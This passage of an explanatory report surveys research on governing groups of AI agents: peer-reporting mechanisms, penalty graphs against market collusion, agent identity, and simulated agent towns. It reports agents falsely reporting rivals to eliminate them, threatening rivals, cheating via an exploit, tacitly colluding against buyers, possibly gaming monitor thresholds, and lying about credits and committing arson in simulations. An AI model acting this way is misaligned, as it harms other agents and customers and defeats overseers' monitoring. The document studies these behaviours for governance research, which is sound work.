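These games also make enforcement easier than it would be outside a laboratory, because the program shows every member of the sanctioning group exactly what the others contributed. Agents that trade or work on a shared codebase usually see only part of what the others do. Punishment or compensation then depends on someone reporting a breach, and an agent that competes with the accused may have a reason to make a false report.

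## Peer reporting and its abuse by competing agents

A platform that cannot watch every agent can ask the agents to report one another. An agent only has to write an accusation and the platform does the rest, so false reports are as easy to make as true ones.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested how language models use such a system. They built three environments in which agents compete for up to 15 rounds:

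| Environment | What an agent does | How it earns | Source of the norms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing | writes posts to advertise a product | 64 simulated users vote for their favourite posts | Meta's advertising policies |
| Chatbot services | answers the same request as a rival | five simulated users choose the better answer | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
| Fishery | takes up to 100 fish a round from a shared lake | one point per fish | a United Nations code for responsible fishing |

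The fishery is a version of GovSim with slower regrowth. The lake holds 3,000 fish, and the stock regrows by at most 225 a round, so three agents that take the maximum can deplete it.

The researchers gave the agents the norms in ordinary language, such as a ban on deceptive claims about products, and told them that everyone was responsible for reporting violations. In each round, an agent could report any number of others and had to give a reason for each report. The only penalty was removal, after which an agent earned nothing. The others saw a list of removed agents, but not who had reported them.

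### Good agents, bad agents and a judge

The researchers deliberately made half the agents in every population bad, using two methods. The first was fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small set of examples. They fine-tuned Qwen3-Next-80B on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The good agents received the same amount of fine-tuning on good advice and secure code, so extra training alone could not explain a difference between the two groups.

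The other way was to prompt the agents. The mildest of three prompts told an agent to win at all costs and ignore ethics, but did not mention reporting. A stronger one hinted that it could use the enforcement system to get rid of competitors, and the strongest told it to use reports to get rid of them. The good agents in these populations got a friendly prompt that told them to report the violations they saw. Because their honest reporting was partly obedience to that prompt, the fine-tuned populations are more informative.

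GPT-5-mini reviewed each agent's last three rounds, including its reasoning, and classified its behavior as "no violation", "uncertain" or "clear violation". Only a "clear violation" counted as breaking a norm, so a report was treated as false if it accused an agent in either of the other two categories.

The researchers compared these judgments with those of a more expensive model, GPT-5.4, which read full transcripts. The two models agreed on 81% to 89% of agents. GPT-5-mini rarely flagged an agent that GPT-5.4 cleared, but it missed 20% to 24% of those that GPT-5.4 flagged. In the chatbot environment, 28% of the agents that GPT-5-mini cleared were violators according to GPT-5.4. Some of the "false" reports were therefore probably true, so the difference between the rates for good and bad agents is more reliable than either rate alone.

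### Reports as a weapon

At first, any report immediately removed its target. The fine-tuned bad agents broke norms far more often than the good ones, and in marketing and chatbot services a much larger share of their reports was false. Nobody had trained or told them to abuse the reporting system. Compliant agents disappeared from these two environments almost as fast as violators.

One bad agent explained that it had reported the seller of a competing product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". This kind of reasoning was far more common among bad agents than good ones. A few bad agents also threatened rivals or privately asked others to report a third agent.

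The instructions in the chatbot environment may have encouraged the abuse. Agents in early trials seldom thought about reporting, so the researchers added a reminder to consider both how to improve their leaderboard position and whether their last opponent had broken a norm. The reminder mentioned competition and reporting together, but it cannot explain why bad agents filed more false reports than good ones, because every agent received it. Ye and Steinhardt describe no such addition in the marketing environment, so that environment provides cleaner evidence.

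The same pattern appeared with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. In marketing, raising the fine-tuning data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples led to more false reports. Adding competitors made no clear difference.

The fishery turned out differently because the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. A marketing agent benefits from the removal of any popular rival, honest or not. But in the fishery, an agent that takes 100 fish reduces the stock ten times as much as one that takes 10. Even a selfish agent therefore gains most by reporting the overfisher, which is also the agent most likely to be breaking the norms.

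Better information may have contributed too, since agents in the fishery saw everyone's catch, while marketing agents saw only the 4 to 16 most popular posts. But it can't be the whole explanation, because agents prompted to win at all costs saw the same catches and still filed many false reports. They eliminated most of the population, and the fishery ended within three rounds.

Agents can also report one another in good faith. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a swarm of mathematics agents at Google DeepMind in which some found an exploit that let them "solve" problems by cheating. About 14% of the agents used it, while 24% refused and took steps such as warning the others, filing bug reports or proposing patches. The exploit still spread, and within 27 minutes the swarm had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. A platform that ignored reports to avoid abuse would also lose warnings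 like these.

### Five ways to handle a report

Ye and Steinhardt kept both voluntary reporting and the removal of agents, but varied what happened between the two. They call the original rule, which removes every reported agent, **Naive**.

Under **Checked**, a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, first compares the accused agent's recent actions with the norms. Unlike the judge, it is not given the agent's reasoning, because a real platform often wouldn't have access to it. The platform removes the accused only if the checker finds a clear violation. However, every report requires a check, and an agent whose accusation fails can try again in the next round.

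**Backfire** removes the reporter if the checker rejects the report. This stops habitual liars quickly but treats an honest mistake as harshly as a lie. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects one true report in five. An agent that files five true reports then has a 67% chance of removal (1 − 0.8⁵), while one that never reports avoids this risk. Selfish agents that understood this rule would leave reporting to others, which is second-order free riding again.

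**RepVote** gives each agent a reputation as a reporter. If the checker has upheld v of its reports and rejected f, its reputation is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent thus starts at 2/3. When an agent reports another, the program adds the reporter's reputation to the accused agent's suspicion score. Once that score reaches 2/3, the checker examines the accused, and the program updates the reporters' reputations and resets the score to zero. One report from a new agent is enough to trigger a check, but agents with poor reputations must combine their reports, so known liars can trigger fewer checks.

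An agent can exploit this formula by mixing true reports with false ones. If half its reports are false, its reputation settles near 1/2, so two of its reports are always enough for a check. **EscRepVote** therefore makes each false report count three times as much as a true one, and makes every further false report count for more than the last. The first adds 3 to the denominator, the second 6, the third 9 and so on, which gives

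(2 + v) / (3 + v + 3 × f(f + 1)/2).

Take a reporter with three valid and three false reports:

| How false reports count | Calculation | Reputation | Reports at this reputation needed for a check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same as valid ones (RepVote) | 5 / (3 + 3 + 3) | 5/9 | 2 |
| Triple | 5 / (3 + 3 + 9) | 1/3 | 2 |
| Triple and escalating (EscRepVote) | 5 / (3 + 3 + 18) | 5/24 | 4 |

The difference grows over time. An agent that files 300 reports and keeps its reputation at 2/3 or higher throughout can include up to 100 false reports under RepVote, 42 if false reports count triple, and only nine under EscRepVote. To include even nine, it must first file many true reports.

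Ostrom's graduated sanctions also increase with repeated offences, but in EscRepVote old offences never expire. The reputation of any agent that keeps making mistakes at a constant rate, however low, eventually falls towards zero. If the checker rejects one in 20 of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reputation is 0.68 after 100 reports and 0.20 after 1,000. Fifteen rounds are probably too few for this to matter, but a platform that ran for months would need to let old mistakes expire.

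### No rule wins everywhere

The researchers ran each mechanism eight times in each of 12 settings, which combined three environments with four kinds of bad agent. As a run proceeds, their score compares the share of violators the platform has removed with the share of compliant agents it has removed. Random removal takes equal shares of both and scores 1. A mechanism scores 2 if, at every point in the run, it has removed twice as large a share of violators as of compliant agents.

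| Mechanism | Settings in which it ranked first | First or second | Lowest score | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Checked | 2 | 3 | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | 5 | 6 | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | 1 | 4 | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | 4 | 11 | 1.77 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings and a close third in the other. Backfire ranked first more often. It did best when the researchers had encouraged agents to abuse reports, because every rejected report removed another bad agent. But with fine-tuned agents in the chatbot environment, it did worse than random removal. Under EscRepVote, a mistaken reporter loses influence but stays, so mistaken reports do less harm than under Backfire. An operator that knows it faces blatant liars might prefer Backfire, while one that doesn't know what to expect has good reason to choose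 EscRepVote.

Checking reports is worthwhile even with a tiny model. Checked outscored Naive in 11 of the 12 settings and had the same rounded score in the other. EscRepVote also usually reduced checking compared with Checked. It used less of the checker's input and output in eight settings, but 71% more in one.

Small differences between scores mean little. In a separate test with four runs per setting, EscRepVote scored 3.40 against fine-tuned marketing agents, compared with 2.76 in the main experiment. The researchers also varied the penalty for false reports in this test. In one setting, the score went from 4.43 to 3.13 to 6.61 to 3.64 as the penalty increased, and they attribute these swings to random variation between runs.

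How the researchers labelled agents could also affect the scores. An agent counts as a violator only if it breaks a norm during the run, so a bad agent that the platform removes before its first violation counts as compliant.

The number of compliant agents removed also depends on the proportion of violators. Suppose that a mechanism removes 60% of violators and 20% of compliant agents. In a population of 50 violators and 50 compliant agents, it removes 30 violators and 10 compliant agents. If only five of the 100 are violators, it removes three of them and 19 compliant agents. The error rates would probably change too, since fewer liars would make fewer false reports, but a result from an evenly divided population is still a poor guide to how many compliant agents a real platform would lose.

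Ye and Steinhardt also note that a sophisticated agent might attack the checker directly, for example by writing posts that a small language model misclassifies as harmless. They did not design their bad agents to do this.

### Removing offenders or deterring them

The score measures whom the platform removed. It does not show whether the prospect of removal made any agent behave better.

Agents had little chance to learn how the enforcement worked. The researchers told them that a report could get its target banned, but did not mention any penalty for false reporting. Agents also did not find out whether the checker had accepted their reports, so an agent under EscRepVote could lose almost all its influence without knowing it. The escalating penalty therefore filtered evidence, but it cannot have deterred agents who did not know about it.

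To measure deterrence, researchers could explain the rules to some populations and not to others, then compare how often the agents still in the game break norms and file false reports. Removing offenders may be enough, even if it deters no one, when offenders are few and stay away after removal. If their operators keep sending replacements that behave the same way, the platform has to keep removing them, and it loses some compliant agents each time.

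### A new name restores a reputation

Removed agents never came back in these simulations. On an open platform, an operator might register the same agent again under another name. The reporter in the example above, with a reputation of 5/24, would need 33 more valid reports to get back to 2/3, whereas a new registration would give it 2/3 immediately. An operator could also file each false report from a new identity, so that the penalty never escalates.

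Economists studied this problem long before language models. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed a large population whose members meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 point each, and two defectors get nothing. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the record attached to each name.

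If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round. This fails when players can change names freely, because a player can defect and then return as a trusted newcomer. One remedy is for established players to sometimes defect against newcomers, who still cooperate, so that starting again under a new name is no longer attractive.

Suppose a tenth of the players are replaced each round. A player that defects gains 1 point now. If it stays in the game and returns under a new name, it risks getting −1 instead of 1 when it meets an established player, and it loses the chance to exploit a newcomer. For these losses to cancel the gain, established players must defect against newcomers about 58% of the time. The average payoff is then about 0.95 points a round, compared with 1 when names are permanent.

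That loss is small, but honest newcomers bear it. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does substantially better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. Players could instead all threaten to stop cooperating after a single defection, but then one mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

A platform faces the same choice when it sets a new agent's starting reputation. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) reports that under its revised scoring system, 23% of honest accounts would still rank higher if they started again under a new name. Starting newcomers lower would reduce this share but put every honest newcomer at a greater disadvantage. Starting them at the median would make about half of honest accounts better off with a new name.

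Entry fees shift the burden onto people with less money. Friedman and Resnick consider a population in which some players mind losing money 100 times as much as others. A fee large enough to stop the wealthy from changing names would cost the poor the equivalent of more than 100 points. The poor can expect to earn only about 10 points before they leave, so they would not join.

A good reputation can tempt an agent to misbehave. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that attracts more business as its record improves. A better record gives the agent more to lose, but customers also entrust it with more that it could take before abandoning its name. A deposit that the agent forfeits after misconduct reduces this temptation, but it also makes honest work more expensive, so the agent may put less effort into quality.

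### Identifying agents without exposing people

Friedman and Resnick preferred "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A trusted intermediary gives each person one pseudonym for each "arena", such as an auction site or a group of support forums. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone can sign a document through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Other members can follow a pseudonym's record but cannot connect it with a person. Newcomers need not accept poor treatment until they earn trust, because they cannot be past offenders using a new pseudonym.

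The method relies on each person being only one person. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that copies of an agent have no biological feature that would tell them apart. A valid credential does not solve this, because hundreds of copies could present the same one at once and inflate the apparent number of participants in a reputation system or a vote, according to *AI Identity* (2026). In the reporting experiment, such copies could make one operator's accusation look like the independent judgement of many agents.

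In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose attaching an identifier to each instance of an AI system, roughly one chat session. The identifier could link to information such as safety certificates, past incidents and the company running the system. It would help an investigator find out which session caused some harm. But a new session gets a new identifier, so a bad record will follow an agent only if the identifier also links to something that lasts, such as the agent's user or operator.

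This link creates the main risk to privacy. A platform that knows who runs each agent could track its users' purchases, health questions or political activity. Chan and colleagues suggest showing different information to different parties, and perhaps revealing a user's identity only to government authorities. They also want services to keep admitting agents without identifiers, possibly with limits on how often these agents can make requests. This keeps the system open, but offenders can return without identifiers unless the limits are strict.

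China has built a national system that separates an agent from its owner's name. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), one government body holds the owner's verified identity and another holds the link between the owner's record and the agent. Platforms see neither, and a legal authority must obtain information from both bodies to trace an agent to its owner. The paper argues that victims need owners to be traceable because an offender's loss of reputation does not compensate them. It also acknowledges that the protection is organisational, not cryptographic, so a state that can compel both bodies can identify any owner. The paper predates the system's public launch and includes no results from actual use.

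Even if a court can trace an agent to its owner, a platform that sees only the agent's identifier cannot tell that a newly registered agent belongs to the owner of one it has just removed. The platform would need a pseudonym for each owner that is the same for all of that owner's agents on the platform but different on other platforms, much like Friedman and Resnick's proposal. An owner's agents would then share a reputation, so the owner could not escape a bad record by making copies. However, one faulty agent could get a company's entire fleet removed.

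## Published rules and automatic penalties in a simulated market

Players in the fisheries and public goods games benefited from cooperating. Competing sellers also benefit from cooperating, but at their customers' expense. A market institution may therefore have to stop agents from cooperating, even if every agent is content with the arrangement.

### Two firms and their customers

In 1838 the economist Antoine Augustin Cournot analysed a market in which each firm chooses how much to produce and total output determines the price. Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 40 per unit. If Q is their combined output, the price is

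P = 100 − Q/2.

| Outcome | Total output | Price | Profit of each firm | Buyers' gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition drives the price down to cost | 120 | 40 | 0 | 3,600 |
| Each firm maximises its own profit | 80 | 60 | 800 | 1,600 |
| The firms collude and act as a monopoly | 60 | 70 | 900 | 900 |

The last column adds up the difference between what buyers were willing to pay for each unit and what they paid. The middle row is the Cournot–Nash equilibrium, in which each firm makes 40 units and neither could earn more by changing only its own output. If the firms collude, they make 30 units each, the same total as a monopolist would make. Compared with the equilibrium, the two firms together gain 200 and the buyers lose 700.

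Each firm is tempted to cheat on such an arrangement. If one keeps to 30 units, the other earns most by making 45, which raises its own profit to 1,012.5 and cuts its partner's to 675. But firms that compete every round can keep output low without communicating, because each expects the other to retaliate if it cheats.

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had language models run two firms that each made two products. One firm made product A for 40 and product B for 50, and the other had the opposite costs. The firms could not communicate, but each came to concentrate on the product it could make more cheaply and left the other to its rival, a pattern called market division. If the division is complete and each firm makes 60 units of one product, each sells at 70 and earns 1,800 a round, compared with 1,444 in equilibrium.

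### A graph of penalties

In January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues published two papers with the main title *Institutional AI*. One sets out the theory, and the other reports an experiment that applied it to Lin and colleagues' market. The experiment used a "governance graph", which lists every standing a firm can have and every permitted move between standings.

| Standing | Consequence | Way back |
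| --- | --- | --- |
| Active | none | – |
| Warning | a public notice | expires after a set time |
| Fined | loses 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and at least $200 | a clean record, or credits for good conduct |
| Suspended | may produce nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds | expires after a set time |
| Credited | a short period of rehabilitation | returns to active |

A machine-readable file, the manifest, contains the graph, the size of the fines and the conditions for each move. A program called the Oracle compares the market's public figures with fixed thresholds. It looks for firms that change output in the same direction at the same time, firms whose outputs stay very similar for several rounds, a product that one firm dominates, and a firm that concentrates on one product. When it finds enough evidence, it opens a case. A second program, the Controller, applies the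 penalty, but it can make only the moves that the manifest lists. It records each move in a log that allows additions but no edits.

The fines are large compared with the gain from collusion. Complete market division earns a firm about 356 more per round than the equilibrium, and a fine of 35% takes 630 of its 1,800 profit. By the deterrence condition p × F > g, that fine deters collusion if the Oracle catches at least 57% of offending rounds. At the top rate of 100%, the Oracle has to catch only about 20%.

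### Results under three regimes

The researchers compared markets with no governance, with a written constitution and with the enforced graph. The constitution was a fixed text in each firm's prompt that prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output to raise prices. It also warned that someone might monitor the firms' decisions. Firms under the graph received a notice of their current standing every round.

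GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the firms in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. Each pair played 15 runs under each regime, for 90 runs per regime.

The researchers measured market division by concentration and specialisation. Concentration is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 if two firms sell equal amounts and 1 if one firm sells everything. Specialisation is the spread of a firm's output across the two products divided by its average output, which is 0 for an even split and 1 if the firm makes only one product. They calculated how far each measure exceeded its equilibrium value and combined the results into a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

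| Measure | No governance | Constitution | Enforced graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Excess concentration | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Excess specialisation (more specialised firm) | 137% | 125% | 27% |

The graph reduced the average tier by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no governance and by 1.21 compared with the constitution, both large effects. All six pairs of models improved, which gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible in this test with six pairs. The constitution had no consistent effect. It lowered the average tier for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

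The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers tuned the graph in pilot runs but describe no similar tuning of the constitution. They dropped versions of the graph that failed to reduce severe market division, and fixed the final version before the main experiment.

### Did buyers benefit?

The collusion tier measures how the firms divided the products, which isn't the same as how much buyers paid. Here are four patterns of output, with the price and the tier that follow from the experiment's formulas:

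| Each firm's output of its cheaper and dearer product | Price | Profit of each firm | Collusion tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 47 and 27 (equilibrium) | 63.3 | 1,444 | 0 |
| 60 and 0 (complete division) | 70.0 | 1,800 | 4 |
| 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | 4 |
| 30 and 30 | 70.0 | 1,500 | 0 |

The third pattern is roughly what Lin and colleagues often observed. It counts as severe collusion, although buyers pay less than in equilibrium and the firms earn slightly less. In the fourth pattern, both firms hold back output of both products. Buyers pay the full monopoly price, yet the tier is 0. (The Oracle might still open a case, because the firms' outputs are so similar.)

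The published profits don't settle the matter. The paper reports a "profit excess" of 26.63 for ungoverned firms, but this figure is the profit of a whole run divided by the equilibrium profit of a single round, minus one. If the runs lasted 28 rounds or more, the ungoverned firms earned less per round on average than they would have in equilibrium. Runs of that length seem likely, since the prompts showed the firms up to 30 rounds of history.

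The enforced graph clearly reduced market division. But the Oracle penalised firms for concentration and specialisation, and the researchers then judged success by the same two quantities. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds. Publishing the manifest would make this easier. For example, a firm can regain good standing once concentration falls to 0.65, which could happen while it still supplies 77% of a product. Average prices under each regime would be a better test of whether buyers benefited.

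### Penalty, monitoring or advice

Firms under the graph differed from the others in several ways at once. The Oracle monitored them and the Controller fined them. Their notices also gave their own standing, their rival's standing, the penalties they had paid and advice on how to recover. Following the advice to "diversify across commodities" directly lowers a firm's specialisation score, whether or not fines deter the firm.

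The experiment cannot separate these influences. The researchers mention pilot runs that varied how prominent the fines were and how the credits worked, but they report no results from them. A regime in which firms received the same notices and advice but paid no fines would help, as would one in which the Controller deducted fines without giving advice. If the regime without fines worked as well as the full graph, personal feedback would explain the result better than deterrence.

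The threat of penalties alone was evidently not enough, because the institution acted in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. On average, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round. Firms may have changed their behavior after losing money, or after reading what the institution required of them.

### False accusations

The researchers set the Oracle's thresholds to avoid false accusations, at the risk of missing some early collusion, but they report no error rate. An error rate would be hard to calculate from these runs because nobody knows which firms were colluding. Two firms may cut output at the same time, which is one of the Oracle's warning signs, because each is responding independently to a fall in price. A firm may also concentrate on a product just because it can make that product more cheaply. The Oracle could open cases against firms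 for being too similar or too different.

Scripted firms would make a cleaner test. A researcher could program two firms to maximise their own profits and ignore future retaliation, then count how often the Oracle flags them as colluding. Repeating the test with scripted cartels would show how many the Oracle misses.

The graph does limit the harm from mistakes. Warnings expire, firms can earn back good standing, and the Controller refused 244 requests for suspension because the evidence had not persisted long enough. But a firm cannot contest a finding, and returning to good standing does not refund a mistaken fine.

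### When a written rule is enough

The constitution failed, but in the August 2026 POLIS study by Abdullah X, agents under a detailed written rule alone committed no violations in 384 episodes. Those agents decided whether to pass a confidential file to an outside organisation, a task that differs from the market in several ways that could explain the different results.

The rule about the file precisely defined a breach as sending it outside without authorisation, and it allowed three alternatives: using an internal route, asking for approval, or removing sensitive content where this was explicitly authorised. In the market, specialisation is a matter of degree, and the constitution did not specify how much was too much. Even in equilibrium, a firm makes nearly twice as much of its cheaper product. The constitution also included an instruction for firms to maximise their own profit, so an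 agent could reasonably conclude that making the cheaper product was allowed.

Obeying the rule about the file also meant giving up very little, because an approved transfer earned 9 points and a forbidden one 10. By contrast, a firm that moves from complete market division to the equilibrium loses a fifth of its profit.

Obeying the constitution's ban on market division would have raised a firm's profit at first and lowered it later, when the rival responded. Starting from complete division, a firm that also makes 20 units of its rival's product earns an extra 200 in that round. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that prohibitions don't reliably bind agents under pressure to optimise. But a firm might also have kept specialising because its stored notes recommended what had worked before, or because it did not recognise its own output as market division.

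The two studies also used different models, and each tested particular wordings, so the failure of one constitution is weak evidence against written rules in general. A useful next test would be to write a numerical limit into the constitution and tell firms each round whether they have exceeded it.

### The case for relying on incentives

The theoretical paper *Institutional AI* concludes much more broadly that safety should not depend on what happens inside an agent. Training and prompts give agents norms in Crawford and Ostrom's sense, with a "must not" but no "or else". A capable agent may ignore a norm that conflicts with its goals, or pretend to follow it during tests. People often follow norms out of guilt or concern for their reputation, but AI systems may have no reliable equivalent. Pierucci and colleagues therefore want institutions to rely on explicit consequences alone.

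They describe this as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts with a desired outcome and works backwards to rules under which self-interested agents would produce it. In their simplest case, the institution catches every breach, so the penalty only has to exceed the most any agent can gain from a breach. The market experiment used the full deterrence condition.

They also argue that institutions are easier to verify than populations. A developer who wants to check how every two agents interact has 4,950 pairs to examine in a population of 100. The graph stays the same however many agents join, and only the work of monitoring them grows. This is an advantage, but the agents still need to be tested together. When both firms make 30 units of each product, they exploit a weakness in the collusion tier that is visible only in their joint behavior. The advantage also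 depends on agents responding to penalties, and whether they do varies by model.

Mechanism design has its own impossibility results. Ghoroghi cites a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an item is worth to them. No set of rules can guarantee at once that every worthwhile trade happens, that no outsider has to subsidise it, and that neither side loses by taking part.

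### The case for well-disposed agents

*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that rules also fail because no contract can cover every situation. For example, a contract can require two companies' agents to develop software together, but if nobody can observe their effort, each agent may do only the minimum that counts as participation.

Their proof groups together situations that a contract cannot distinguish. The contract must apply the same rule throughout each group, even if the best action varies within the group. The proof also relies on the assumption that, under any mechanism of the kind considered, self-interested agents have some chance of facing a situation in which they would not settle on the best outcome. The average result must then fall short of the best possible one.

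The result depends mostly on that assumption, because if self-interested agents sometimes miss the best outcome under every mechanism considered, a loss on average follows almost immediately. Huang and colleagues accept that the result does not apply where contracts can cover everything, or where unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. The proof therefore shows when rules fall short, but not how often or by how much.

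They propose agents that give weight to others' payoffs. If u is an agent's own payoff and W is the total payoff of all the players, a prosocial agent maximises

u + λW,

where λ is zero for a selfish agent and larger for one that cares more about the group. In their experiments, they told selfish agents to maximise their own payoff and prosocial agents to maximise the group's.

Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.1-Fast, played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player also chose high or low effort. Contracts could depend on whether a player cooperated but not on its effort. The table gives the average score, where 100 means reaching the best joint outcome every time.

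| Contract | Selfish agents | Agents told neither | Prosocial agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Written but not enforced | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Enforced by code | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

Enforcement helped selfish agents, but they could still put in less effort on work the contract could not cover. In the version without hidden effort, an enforced contract left a gap of only 16 points between selfish and prosocial agents, which could be due to chance. Most surprisingly, agents given no instruction to be selfish or prosocial (middle column) did about as well with an unenforced agreement as with an enforced one. A written agreement can therefore be very effective without enforcement when agents haven't been told to put their own payoff first.

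Huang and colleagues also ran a version of GovSim's fishery. Making all the agents prosocial instead of selfish lengthened survival by about four months on average. When contracts were enforced, agents often set catch limits far below what the lake could sustain, and they renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which a contract was needlessly strict.

The prosocial agents' near-perfect scores are less impressive because the researchers prompted these agents to help the group. The experiment does not show how to produce agents that would do so if their owners wanted something else. The prompt also helps explain why the market experiment had a different result. It replaced the agents' goal, whereas the constitution in the market experiment added a prohibition and kept the goal of maximising profit.

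W includes only the players, which creates another problem in the market. With λ at 1, the two firms that make one product at a cost of 40 reduce their total output from 80 to about 69 out of concern for each other, and the price rises from 60 to nearly 66. As λ grows, output approaches 60, the monopoly level, so agents that are perfectly prosocial towards each other would form a cartel. The buyers would benefit only if the firms' goal included the buyers' welfare too, so someone has to decide whose welfare the agents should consider. Huang and colleagues chose games in which this problem doesn't arise.

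Prosocial agents are also easy to exploit, and a single selfish agent can ruin a shared fishery. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* notes that prosocial prompts and training help only when developers and users choose to adopt them. A platform that admits strangers' agents cannot count on their developers and users to do so. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents could inspect one another's code for a prosocial goal before working together, but someone would have to define the test and deal with agents that fail it or cheat.

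The two positions are therefore closer than they sound. Huang and Jin worked on both the proof and the position paper by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, which argues that aligned individuals are not enough and that groups need institutions. Rules are most useful against conduct that an outsider can observe and measure, while good dispositions matter most for conduct that rules cannot control, such as hidden effort, provided that those dispositions extend to people outside the group.

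### Who checks the enforcer?

In the market experiment, the same researchers wrote the manifest, set the thresholds, ran the Oracle and the Controller, and evaluated the results. In a real market, whoever controls these programs could favour one firm, ignore a cartel or quietly change a threshold.

The manifest and the log make some of this easier to detect. Every run records a digital fingerprint of the manifest, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Each log entry carries the same code and the evidence for any penalty, so an auditor can check whether the Controller followed the published rules without access to the firms' models. But an operator that held the only copy of the log could replace all of it, so someone independent would also need to keep a copy. An auditor also cannot tell from the log whether the thresholds were sensible or the sales figures given to the Oracle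 were true. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues leave the rules for changing an institution, and any separation of powers within it, to future work.

Who appoints the enforcer matters just as much. In Ostrom's successful communities, monitors usually answered to the people who used the resource. But firms in a market might appoint a lenient monitor, and if they voted on the rules, they could legalise the cartel. The enforcer therefore needs to answer to the buyers or to a public authority. It should not keep the fines, because it would then profit from false accusations. A competition authority could approve the manifest, a separate operator could run the programs, and an independent body could hear appeals from firms that dispute a penalty and from buyers who believe the Oracle has missed a cartel.

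## Open-ended agent societies: Emergence World and Moltbook

In a fishery or a two-firm market, agents have a handful of possible actions, and the researchers know in advance which ones will harm the group. Agents in ordinary use can do much more and may run for weeks. Emergence AI, a New York startup, tried to approximate those conditions by running language models in simulated towns for up to 15 days.

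The company's paper, *Emergence World*, describes five towns of ten agents each. Four towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. Every town had the same ten characters with the same jobs, and the same map, five-article constitution and 120 or so tools (commands for moving, talking, writing, voting and so on).

Each agent started with three credits and constantly lost energy. Recharging cost credits, and an agent whose energy reached zero died. Agents could earn credits by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. They could also steal up to ten credits from a nearby agent, punch one another, or set fire to a building, which closed it for four hours.

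A proposal passed once seven of the ten agents, including its author, supported it. A separate language model then carried it out, for example by amending the constitution or removing an agent from the town.

### Crimes, survivors and votes

The crime figures below are counts of successful punches, thefts and arson attacks from the company's earlier web announcement, also called *Emergence World*. Most of the other information comes from the paper.

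| Town | Crimes | Survivors | Votes | New constitutional articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 0 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 | a moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok | 183 | 0 (all dead in about four days) | few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) | none | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | many, with approval close to 55% | 15 |

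Less crime did not mean better survival. The town with the most crime kept all its agents alive, while the GPT-5-mini agents broke almost no rules and died because they did not do what was needed to get energy.

Emergence AI describes the Claude town's 98% approval rate as rubber-stamping. The voting procedure may have inflated the rate, because a proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author had voted for it, so the remaining three may never have had a chance to object.

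The Claude town also had the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent told others it had no credits and needed help when the town's records showed it had some. The mixed town had seven, the Grok town four and the Gemini town three. Lying was also against the rules, but it did not appear in the crime count because it required no special tool.

The company's announcement reports 352 crimes in the mixed town, but the breakdown by agent in its paper adds up to 237, with no explanation of the difference. The paper's appendix also attributes 56 arson attacks to one agent, Flora, while the breakdown lists 28 for Flora and 55 for the whole town. The appendix probably attributes roughly the whole town's total to Flora by mistake.

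Some press accounts add errors. heise's *Research simulation* reports that the GPT-5-mini town enacted two laws, but no proposal could have passed there because nobody voted.

### Which town burned?

In the best-known episode, two agents, Mira and Flora, labelled each other as romantic partners and then went on an arson spree. Il Giornale's *Altro che Bonnie e Clyde* places them in the Gemini town and reports that Flora later voted for her own removal. SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation* and Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026) place them in the mixed town, and Huxiu reports that Mira cast that vote.

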